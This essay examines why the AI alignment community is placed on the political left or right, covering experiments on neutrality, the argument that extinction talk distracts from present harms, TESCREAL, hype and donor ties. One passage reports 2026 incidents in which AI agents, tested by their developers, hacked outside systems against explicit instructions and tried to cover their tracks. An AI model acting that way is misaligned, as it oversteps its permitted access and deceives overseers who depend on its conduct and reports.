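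If this carries over to AI, an alignment researcher who avoided a question about inequality would seem conservative in Berkeley, and one who avoided a question about China would seem left-wing to Republican lawmakers. But in these experiments, somebody asked the speaker a direct question. Most alignment researchers who don't mention inequality have just given a talk about something else, and their silence is weaker evidence of a hidden opinion. The experiments are a better guide to how audiences react when a researcher avoids a question after a talk.

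Declining to take a political side can also reduce trust. Observers in Silver and Shaw's experiments often trusted a person who wouldn't take a side less than one who openly disagreed with them. Most people don't anticipate this. In a follow-up study, 495 people imagined wanting the trust of colleagues they disagreed with about politics, and 63 percent said they would try to stay out of it if a colleague asked for their opinion.

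Other researchers found a similar penalty for people who say they are neutral. Kelly (2026) reports in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* that Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia and two colleagues ran eleven studies in North America. In one, 600 people read about a colleague who supported more immigration, opposed it or was neutral. They rated the neutral colleague as poorly on morality as a colleague who disagreed with them.

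Silver and Shaw found that the distrust weakens when neutrality seems sincere, for instance because the speaker doesn't know enough about the issue or has long been undecided. They also suspect that people make allowances for judges, journalists and others whose jobs require impartiality, though they didn't test this. Audiences might make the same allowance for an alignment researcher they see as a technical expert, but probably not for one they see as a campaigner.

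Researchers could easily test the hypothesis on AI by showing people the same short talk about extinction, with or without a sentence on inequality and a sentence on China, and asking them to guess the speaker's politics. They should include "neither" as an answer, since the worked example suggests that much of the error comes from leaving it out.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

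There are better tests of the idea that attention is a fixed sum, because critics of the alignment community have made the specific claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Timnit Gebru has called it a diversion, and a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar case. The claim also comes from outside the left. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, argued that speculation about the future shouldn't crowd out current problems.

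Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the claim out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
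- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms of today's AI.

The philosophers found little support for the claim that fear of AI attracted investment. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Even if the fear had attracted money, some of that money could have gone towards fixing current problems. Many executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists with no AI company to protect. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper therefore isn't neutral, though its points about cause and effect don't depend on who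 made them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives make people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by ideology and gender. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

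Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

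If the distraction claim were true, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and everything else from 1 to 10. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and a few were bound to look true by chance.

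| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people take it more seriously but didn't consistently make them take immediate harms less seriously. In Study 1, reading about extinction made them think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

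The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for counting it as evidence of distraction. The fall didn't reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every harm instead of one. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the experiments can't rule out a small effect in Britain.

The experiments are also limited because participants read a few headlines once, rather than following the news for years. They could also rate one harm higher without rating another lower, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the findings are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but do not settle what happens to funding,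 expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the findings with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI, used to believe the distraction argument and has publicly said he was wrong. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces remarks in which he distinguishes between distraction in people's opinions and in the coalitions that influence policy, and says he doesn't think either has happened. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example, and says the two communities have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

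Some other evidence about institutions supports him. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings about extinction had become famous, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. But at the international summit Rishi Sunak hosted that November, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing bodies were better placed to handle those harms. So one issue can crowd out others at a single event, even if there is little sign of this across the whole field. Neither case shows what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction.

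*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* suggests that the AI ethics community has hurt efforts to prevent extinction, rather than the reverse. Its author thinks that community's causes have made the Trump administration distrust the word "safety", so officials dismiss warnings about extinction before hearing them. One reader objected that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't cover whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. Another noted that committed members of each camp often dismiss the other's concerns, even if casual readers of headlines don't.

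Even if campaigning on one issue were proven to distract from others, that wouldn't show that the campaigners were conservative. A socialist who campaigns against factory farming may take up attention that could have gone to wages, but that isn't a reason to think they oppose higher wages.

### Does strict focus protect against labels?

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, advises advocates against taking up other issues, although doing so might help if listeners punish silence. It asks readers to imagine an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but between appearances she constantly posts about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was and see it as one more political cause.

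The essay accepts that advocates need some politics, since they want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing, treaties and control over computing power, from "hobby" politics, such as opinions on the Middle East, immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco. Hobby politics uses up credibility that the whole movement shares. The essay also draws on the history of the climate movement and proposes three rules. Organisations should endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety, and take no position on other subjects. People in more public roles should keep their other causes more private. The movement should seek champions on both the left and the right.

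Research on political parties gives this advice some support. *Crowding Out & Partisan Issue Priorities*, from the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, describes a poll of voters in battleground states about their own priorities and those of each party. Independents' top priority was affordable prices. They thought Democrats cared about prices, but also about so much else that no clear priority stood out. The institute concludes that voters don't believe a party can care about everything and still give each issue enough attention. Voters may therefore assume that attention to one issue takes attention away from others, even when it doesn't. But this is the institute's interpretation of a single poll, and people may judge a movement with one aim differently from a party that has to govern.

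Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Avoiding the left has already done damage. One reader thinks it led people who cared about safety to join AI companies, where they helped to speed up the race. If they had belonged to the left, they would have been warier of the profit motive. Another replied that most people at these companies are apolitical and simply like the work.
- Some campaigners have many causes and keep their credibility. Richard Stallman, the free-software activist, posts about everything from foreign politics to terminology, yet one reader never doubted that he regards climate change as an existential threat. The same reader did doubt Greta Thunberg, who seemed to have dropped the climate for other causes. The essay's author answered that Stallman's manner had repeatedly hurt his own causes.
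- Many people in the movement don't think they have a second cause. They see AI risk and other social problems as results of one failure, which is that people can't coordinate.

The third objection shows how hard it is to draw the essay's line. Someone who thinks bad coordination causes both housing shortages and the AI race will see a post about housing as part of the argument, but a stranger who sees only the post won't know about that connection.

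Some advocates reject a narrow focus altogether. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that problems such as jobs and surveillance are what people feel now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He thinks the movement can't match the industry's money unless it joins forces with other groups. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also support a broader message, arguing that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that such a broad movement would become an "omnicause" and eventually drop extinction, the issue it began with.

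The two sides of this debate mostly have different secondary issues in mind. Nobody expects an astronomer warning about an asteroid to discuss zoning, so she loses nothing by leaving it out, and the essay is right that bringing it up could hurt her. The same goes for an alignment researcher's opinions on the Middle East. But if deflecting the asteroid could move the impact from a rich country to a poor one, and she never mentioned that, people would have good reason to ask whose side she was on. Unemployment, discrimination and the power of AI companies are more like this case than like zoning, because they involve the same technology as catastrophic risk and often the same laws. Silence about them is more suspicious, so McCoy has the better argument there.

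Mentioning inequality is risky too. In the worked example, 750 of the original 1,000 speakers mention it, and 84 percent of those are progressive. A Republican lawmaker who had learned this pattern would therefore take a mention of inequality as a sign that the speaker was on the left. An advocate who mostly addresses conservatives risks more by mentioning inequality than by leaving it out, and the reverse is true for one who mostly addresses progressives. Someone whose talks end up online can't choose the audience, so some listeners will label them conservative and others progressive whatever they do.

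Giving an honest reason for the narrow focus may reduce the damage with either audience. In Silver and Shaw's follow-up study, nearly half of the people who tried to stay out of an argument gave no reason, and about three-quarters of participants thought a short answer would work better than an explanation. But the experiments suggest a reason can help if it makes the silence seem less strategic. An alignment researcher asked about AI and wages could say that the issue matters, that they have never studied labour economics, and that they would trust an economist's answer over their own.

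## Why do critics on the left place the alignment community on the right?

Left-wing critics who place the alignment community on the right usually mean that its ideas have an ugly history, or that its work serves rich people and the companies building AI. For a socialist, helping those companies is right-wing whoever does it, so a lifelong Democrat who works on alignment can end up with the label. These critics rarely claim that the community's members vote Republican.

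### Seven movements and eugenics

The most ambitious of these arguments comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any mental task a person can. They blame a group of overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

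- **T**ranshumanism aims to enhance people with technology. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives indefinitely long lives and a sense of echolocation as examples of what transhumanists want.
- **E**xtropianism is a libertarian branch of transhumanism that began in California in the late 1980s.
- **S**ingularitarianism expects machines to improve themselves until progress is too fast for people to follow.
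- **C**osmism, in its modern form, hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
- **R**ationalism, **E**ffective **A**ltruism and **L**ongtermism are the movements closest to alignment research.

The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so a promise of "safe AGI" means little.
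2. Some other belief must therefore make AGI look worth building. Gebru and Torres find it in the seven movements, which share members and a hope of technological utopia.
3. These movements descend from eugenics. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and a second wave replaced breeding with genetic engineering and other technologies. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.
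4. The old eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI. Its products harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and give up on AGI.

Even if this history is correct, it doesn't put anyone on the right. Many early eugenicists were socialists, including Sidney Webb, who drafted the British Labour Party's commitment to common ownership. Movements with the same origins can have opposite goals. Some transhumanists hope to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky, who was one himself, wants governments to forbid it. In a digest of the paper, Globaia cautions that people associated with these ideologies don't all believe everything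 on the list, and that the paper's claim is about the race to build AGI. An alignment researcher who wants to stop that race would agree with much of what Gebru and Torres recommend.

The fourth step matters most, and it doesn't depend on the third. If people who build AI hold discriminatory attitudes today, that is a serious problem whatever Huxley believed, but his beliefs are no reason to blame people who don't hold such attitudes. Evidence about present attitudes is thin. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that even critics of the seven movements are uncertain how many AI developers endorse them. It suggests borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a particular conception of it. Someone can reject the conception of AI safety in which AGI leads humanity to a glorious future among the stars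 and still want AI to be safe.

### Money and company

Gebru and Torres have stronger evidence when they connect the community to AI companies. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped the AI laboratory DeepMind get early funding. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist prominent on the American right, was an early investor in DeepMind and an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, though he has since turned against the people who warn about AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded a lot of alignment research and led Anthropic's first large investment round.

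The community also depends on a few very rich people. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was another large funder of effective altruism until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Critics told Politico and other outlets that such money was buying influence in Washington. Bristow and colleagues list conflicts of interest among political advisers as one of the AI ethics community's complaints.

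These ties are documented, and critics infer from them that the community won't seriously threaten the industry that made its funders rich. Many researchers who fear AI have taken jobs at the companies building it, which supports that inference. But Yudkowsky's institute, which has received money from several of these donors, campaigns to shut down work on superintelligence. The donors' party politics don't fit the right-wing label either. Moskovitz has been one of the Democrats' biggest donors, and Bankman-Fried openly gave them tens of millions of dollars, although he later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much. A socialist could consistently reply that a billionaire's influence is a problem whichever party he prefers, but that reasoning would put much of the Democratic Party on the right too.

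Facts also support the charge that the community associates with libertarians and "race science". Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom all wrote for the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and about a quarter of LessWrong users are still libertarians. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, but many critics thought he had not rejected the claim about intelligence. In 2024 a forecasting conference held at a Berkeley venue run by LessWrong's team invited several speakers known for their views on race and intelligence. Rationalists and effective altruists argued for weeks about whether the conference should have invited them.

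Some critics also infer that alignment research itself expresses these views. But a method for detecting when an AI system lies works equally well whatever its inventor thinks about race. The associations are better evidence about who feels welcome in the community than about the research. A Black researcher has good reason to avoid the community because of them, and the field then has fewer people who would notice what it overlooks.

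Some critics think privilege explains the fear of extinction from AI. Bristow and colleagues cite the view that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. On this view, a wealthy programmer doesn't expect an algorithm to deny him a loan or mistakenly send the police to his door, so extinction is the only AI risk he fears. This could explain why some researchers rank the risks as they do, but not why more than a quarter of American voters say extinction from AI is likely.

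### Is extinction talk advertising?

A company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, made this argument in a Los Angeles Times column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". Others use "criti-hype", a word that the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021, for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it.

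Some of the alleged gains, such as investment and influence over policy, also appear in the distraction argument. Bristow and colleagues add that new rules may burden small competitors more than large ones, and that talk of extinction makes a company's work sound important, which helps with recruitment. The argument doesn't require anyone to lie, since academics who sincerely fear AI can advance a company's interests without meaning to.

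The argument that AI risk is hype is popular on the left. After the warnings of September 2026, the British socialist Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) accepts that suspicion is reasonable after the technology industry's expensive promises about cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But he points out that the wolf does come in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Past exaggeration is a reason to examine the evidence carefully rather than dismiss the risk without examining it.

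The incidents of 2026 are part of that evidence. According to Phillips, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions to stay off the internet and tried to cover their tracks. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other public services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. These incidents show that developers can lose control of systems they are testing, which critics could until recently dismiss as science fiction, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone. The advertising argument has a weakness if sceptics treat stories about an unstoppable model as good publicity too, because then no incident could count against it.

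Some of the people giving the warnings have also acted against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." That November, around the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Phillips also mentions people with no AI company to promote, such as Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who has warned about the risk to banks.

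Coxon's resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't refute the claim that even sincere warnings help the companies, because that claim is about effects. The evidence for it is mixed so far. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the idea that fear of AI attracted investment, and the warnings have since led to a bill that would let courts dissolve an AI company. If the companies meant the warnings as advertising, they took a large risk of provoking lawmakers.

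### Who controls AI?

Many members of the AI ethics community would object to alignment research even if everyone in it were poor and sincere. They think alignment researchers ask whether people can control AI before asking which people should control it. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the institute argues that the public doesn't understand how far the industry's incentives conflict with working people's interests. It blames this partly on the attention given to existential risk and to bias as a technical fault, so it is also criticizing its own side.

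The two communities clashed over this in March 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. As evidence that AI was dangerous, the letter cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without understanding them.

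The four replied within days. They agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as labelling AI-generated media, but objected that it focused on imaginary digital minds and neglected what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They saw the race to build AI as a series of choices that companies made for profit and that regulation could change, whereas the letter treated it as something people could only slow down.

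The letter did address power, saying that unelected technology leaders shouldn't decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Alignment researchers have written more about the subject since, including a 2025 report by the research group Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. But a coup is an unusual abuse of power. A company that stays within the law, pays its data workers very little and becomes richer than most governments would be abusing its power by AI Now's standard but not by Forethought's. The critics are right that the alignment community has written less about companies like that.

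Bristow and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2023, describe a false binary between a camp concerned with AI's present harms and one concerned with extinction. They argue that neither camp trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and that both support many of the same policies and fear that today's design mistakes will be hard to undo. Many people belong to neither camp. According to the stereotypes the paper disputes, the first camp treats present harms as social problems and thinks AI is overhyped, while the second treats extinction as a technical problem and believes the hype. The paper draws on published arguments, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common each view is.

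One of the real differences between alignment research and AI ethics is moral. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future ones, while AI ethics gives priority to whoever is worst off. Suppose a regulator can spend its budget either on slightly reducing the risk of a disaster that would kill millions or on ending a biased welfare system that is hurting 10,000 poor families now. A utilitarian would choose whichever option prevents more expected harm, but an egalitarian may choose to help the families even if that prevents less. American conservatives seldom reason in either way, but a willingness to let the poor wait looks right-wing to an egalitarian.

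The other difference is about facts, and Bristow and colleagues think it may be the root of the conflict. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents nobody can control, while the AI ethics community considers this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Much of the mistrust follows from this disagreement, because someone who is sure there is no danger needs another explanation for why well-paid people keep warning about it, and self-interest is the obvious one. If so, a critic who came to believe the danger was real would have much less reason to place the community on the right.

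### How the left divided

In 2024 the American left-wing magazine Jacobin ran a cover story by the journalist Garrison Lovely that took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, he complained that the left was giving up its chance to shape a technology that could remake society. His left-wing friends told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, but this didn't reassure him.

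Two years later, many left-wing intellectuals still thought there was little to discuss. *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans's 2026 essay in Transformer, quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 describing chatbots as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls them "spicy autocomplete". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender, who argues that a model trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what words mean. Kagan-Kans answers that predicting words across millions of different cases may force a system to build some representation of the world. He also notes that no improvement in AI could count against a claim that meaning is impossible in principle, so Bender's claim is philosophical and we can learn little from it about what AI can do.

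That is his best point, because a system can steal a password without understanding the word in Bender's sense. He is less fair when he mocks the left for believing both that bosses will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work, since both can be true. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* describes companies that claimed to have replaced workers with AI and later quietly rehired them or hired gig workers. It argues that the larger danger to jobs is a collapse of the investment boom.

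Kagan-Kans quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks the interesting discussion of humanity's long-range future has moved to the right because the left abandoned it. If that shift means most of the magazines that take advanced AI seriously are conservative, a reader may reasonably assume that anyone else who takes it seriously is conservative too.

The replies disagreed about whether the left had given up. Merchant's *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* pointed to successful local campaigns against data centres, the actors' and screenwriters' strikes of 2023 and a Californian bill to limit automated management. Merchant said in a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment that he doesn't think AI is useless, but he suspected that the complaint was meant to change the terms of the debate. The gaming site Aftermath was harsher and endorsed his view that most of this debate serves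 as advertising.

Catherine Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, although her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that whether AI is truly intelligent hardly matters politically, because it is changing society either way, and nobody can lead a movement against a technology they have called unimportant. She also thinks the left talks too much about structures such as corporate power and too little about what people feel when a chatbot replaces a friend or takes up their children's attention. She says Steve Bannon made the most compelling case for regulation she had heard.

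By September 2026 Jacobin was publishing both sides. A week after Phillips's essay, Branko Marcetic argued in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that the debate over extinction is mostly beside the point, because AI is already dangerous even though it is still stupid. He cites a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's output falsely included parts for a nuclear weapons programme in the cargo, and military planes had taken off to help intercept the ship before officials realised the mistake. Marcetic doesn't deny that superintelligence could threaten humanity. His example suggests that the two camps could agree on some dangers, since both would consider a nuclear war started by a chatbot's error a catastrophe.

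Left-wing politicians took up the concern about AI catastrophe sooner than left-wing writers did. Bernie Sanders warned in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

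*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

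Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence addresses a danger the alignment community warns about, but its sponsors blame the left's usual opponents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". A socialist can evidently believe in extinction risk and still ask who owns the machines. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, but Sanders and Casar want it to be a top priority for Democrats when they control both chambers. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for the same pause and ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

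Several employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill, including two whose employers were trying to build the superintelligence it would ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but spoke for himself, expected the present course to end in an existential catastrophe.

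## Why do critics on the right place the alignment community on the left?

Critics on the right mostly infer the alignment community's politics from its political ties and its vocabulary. Its largest funder gives to Democrats, and several of Joe Biden's AI officials went on to work for Anthropic. People who fear extinction call their aim "safety", as do people who want chatbots to avoid racism and misinformation. Technology investors drew most of these connections between 2023 and 2025, and in September 2026 Donald Trump reduced them to a charge against the "Radical Left" that many conservatives don't accept.

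### How "safety" came to sound left-wing

Marc Andreessen set out much of the case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023. He thought the fear that AI would kill everyone was mistaken because software isn't alive and doesn't want anything. He also thought that people who feared AI would spread hate speech and misinformation had partly taken over the alignment movement. He argued that social media rules against a few terrible things had grown into rules against ordinary opinions. He expected the same to happen with AI, and asked whose values it was supposed to be aligned with.

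His point about machines has nothing to do with left or right, and it isn't a good reason to dismiss the danger. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but it still takes its opponent's queen. His point about speech is political, but it concerns a different group. He knew this, and remarked that people who feared extinction were frustrated that the words had changed meaning.

In October 2023 Andreessen stopped making that distinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "existential risk" among hostile ideas, along with "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", and traced many of them to communism. But he wrote that techno-optimists could be on the left or the right.

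Two weeks later, on 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control by deception. Other sections told agencies to prevent discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and to develop ways of labelling AI-generated media. Anyone who disliked the order could reject all of these together. Republicans did so in their July 2024 platform, promising to repeal an order that they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

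By then many conservatives had also encountered chatbots they considered "woke". Early in 2023 users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Biden but not one praising Trump. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google temporarily stopped it from generating images of people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where that made no sense.

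The charge spread to alignment partly because of a shared technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worried about losing control of AI, helped develop the method in 2017. Companies later used it to make chatbots polite and stop them from giving offensive answers. A conservative who complained that "alignment" had made a chatbot preachy could therefore be right about the method, even though its inventors had been trying to solve a different problem.

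The complaint about bias has some basis. Stanford researchers found in 2025 that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing slant in popular chatbots' answers to many political questions. The liberal economist Paul Krugman argues instead, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, that chatbots mostly summarise expert opinion, which conflicts with Republican positions on climate change and tax cuts. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither shows whether a more capable system would stay under human control. Some people on the right treat "woke AI" as a safety problem. Elon Musk warned in 2022 that training AI to be woke meant training it to lie, which he called deadly.

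### Vance and the "communist" technology

JD Vance combined these complaints at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He mocked Gemini's pictures and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

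That May, Vance spoke at a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas and mentioned the claim that cryptocurrency is a right-leaning technology and that AI is "a left-leaning or a communist technology". According to Krugman, Vance thought the claim was overstated but contained "a fundamental element of truth". The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Peter Thiel said that AI helped governments centralise data and control, while cryptocurrency helped individuals escape them.

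The remark is about the technology, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that Vance considers AI safety left-wing. If AI favours central control, conservatives have more reason to restrain it, and the people building it fastest are helping the left. Thiel's reasoning also supports the alignment community's worry that a small group could use AI to seize power.

Vance had not dismissed the danger. In an interview that May with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

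### Donors and former officials

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, made the fullest argument that the alignment community belongs to the left. That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company builds. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

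Sacks had already described a network behind the strategy. He said billionaires sympathetic to effective altruism funded research groups, which supplied ideas and staff to Biden's administration, and the staff then moved to Anthropic. Much of this is true. Dustin Moskovitz has funded the Democrats and alignment research, and was an early investor in Anthropic. His foundation funded a fellowship programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American AI Safety Institute, both went on to work with Anthropic.

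These facts are good evidence of influence, but donors' party ties are a poor guide to whether an idea is left-wing. Moskovitz's foundation also pays for malaria nets, which few people consider a Democratic cause. Counting only Moskovitz makes AI safety look Democratic, but Musk also gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and he spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024.

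The donors' financial interests are a separate matter, and critics who raise them should apply the same standard to everyone. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. These shares give him a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, but they don't show that his position is wrong.

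Former officials' careers are even weaker evidence of the community's politics, because a company that wants influence hires people from whichever party it needs to persuade. In early 2025, most people with recent experience of federal AI policy had worked for Biden, because he had just left office. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, has since joined Anthropic's board, and OpenAI employs Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's second administration.

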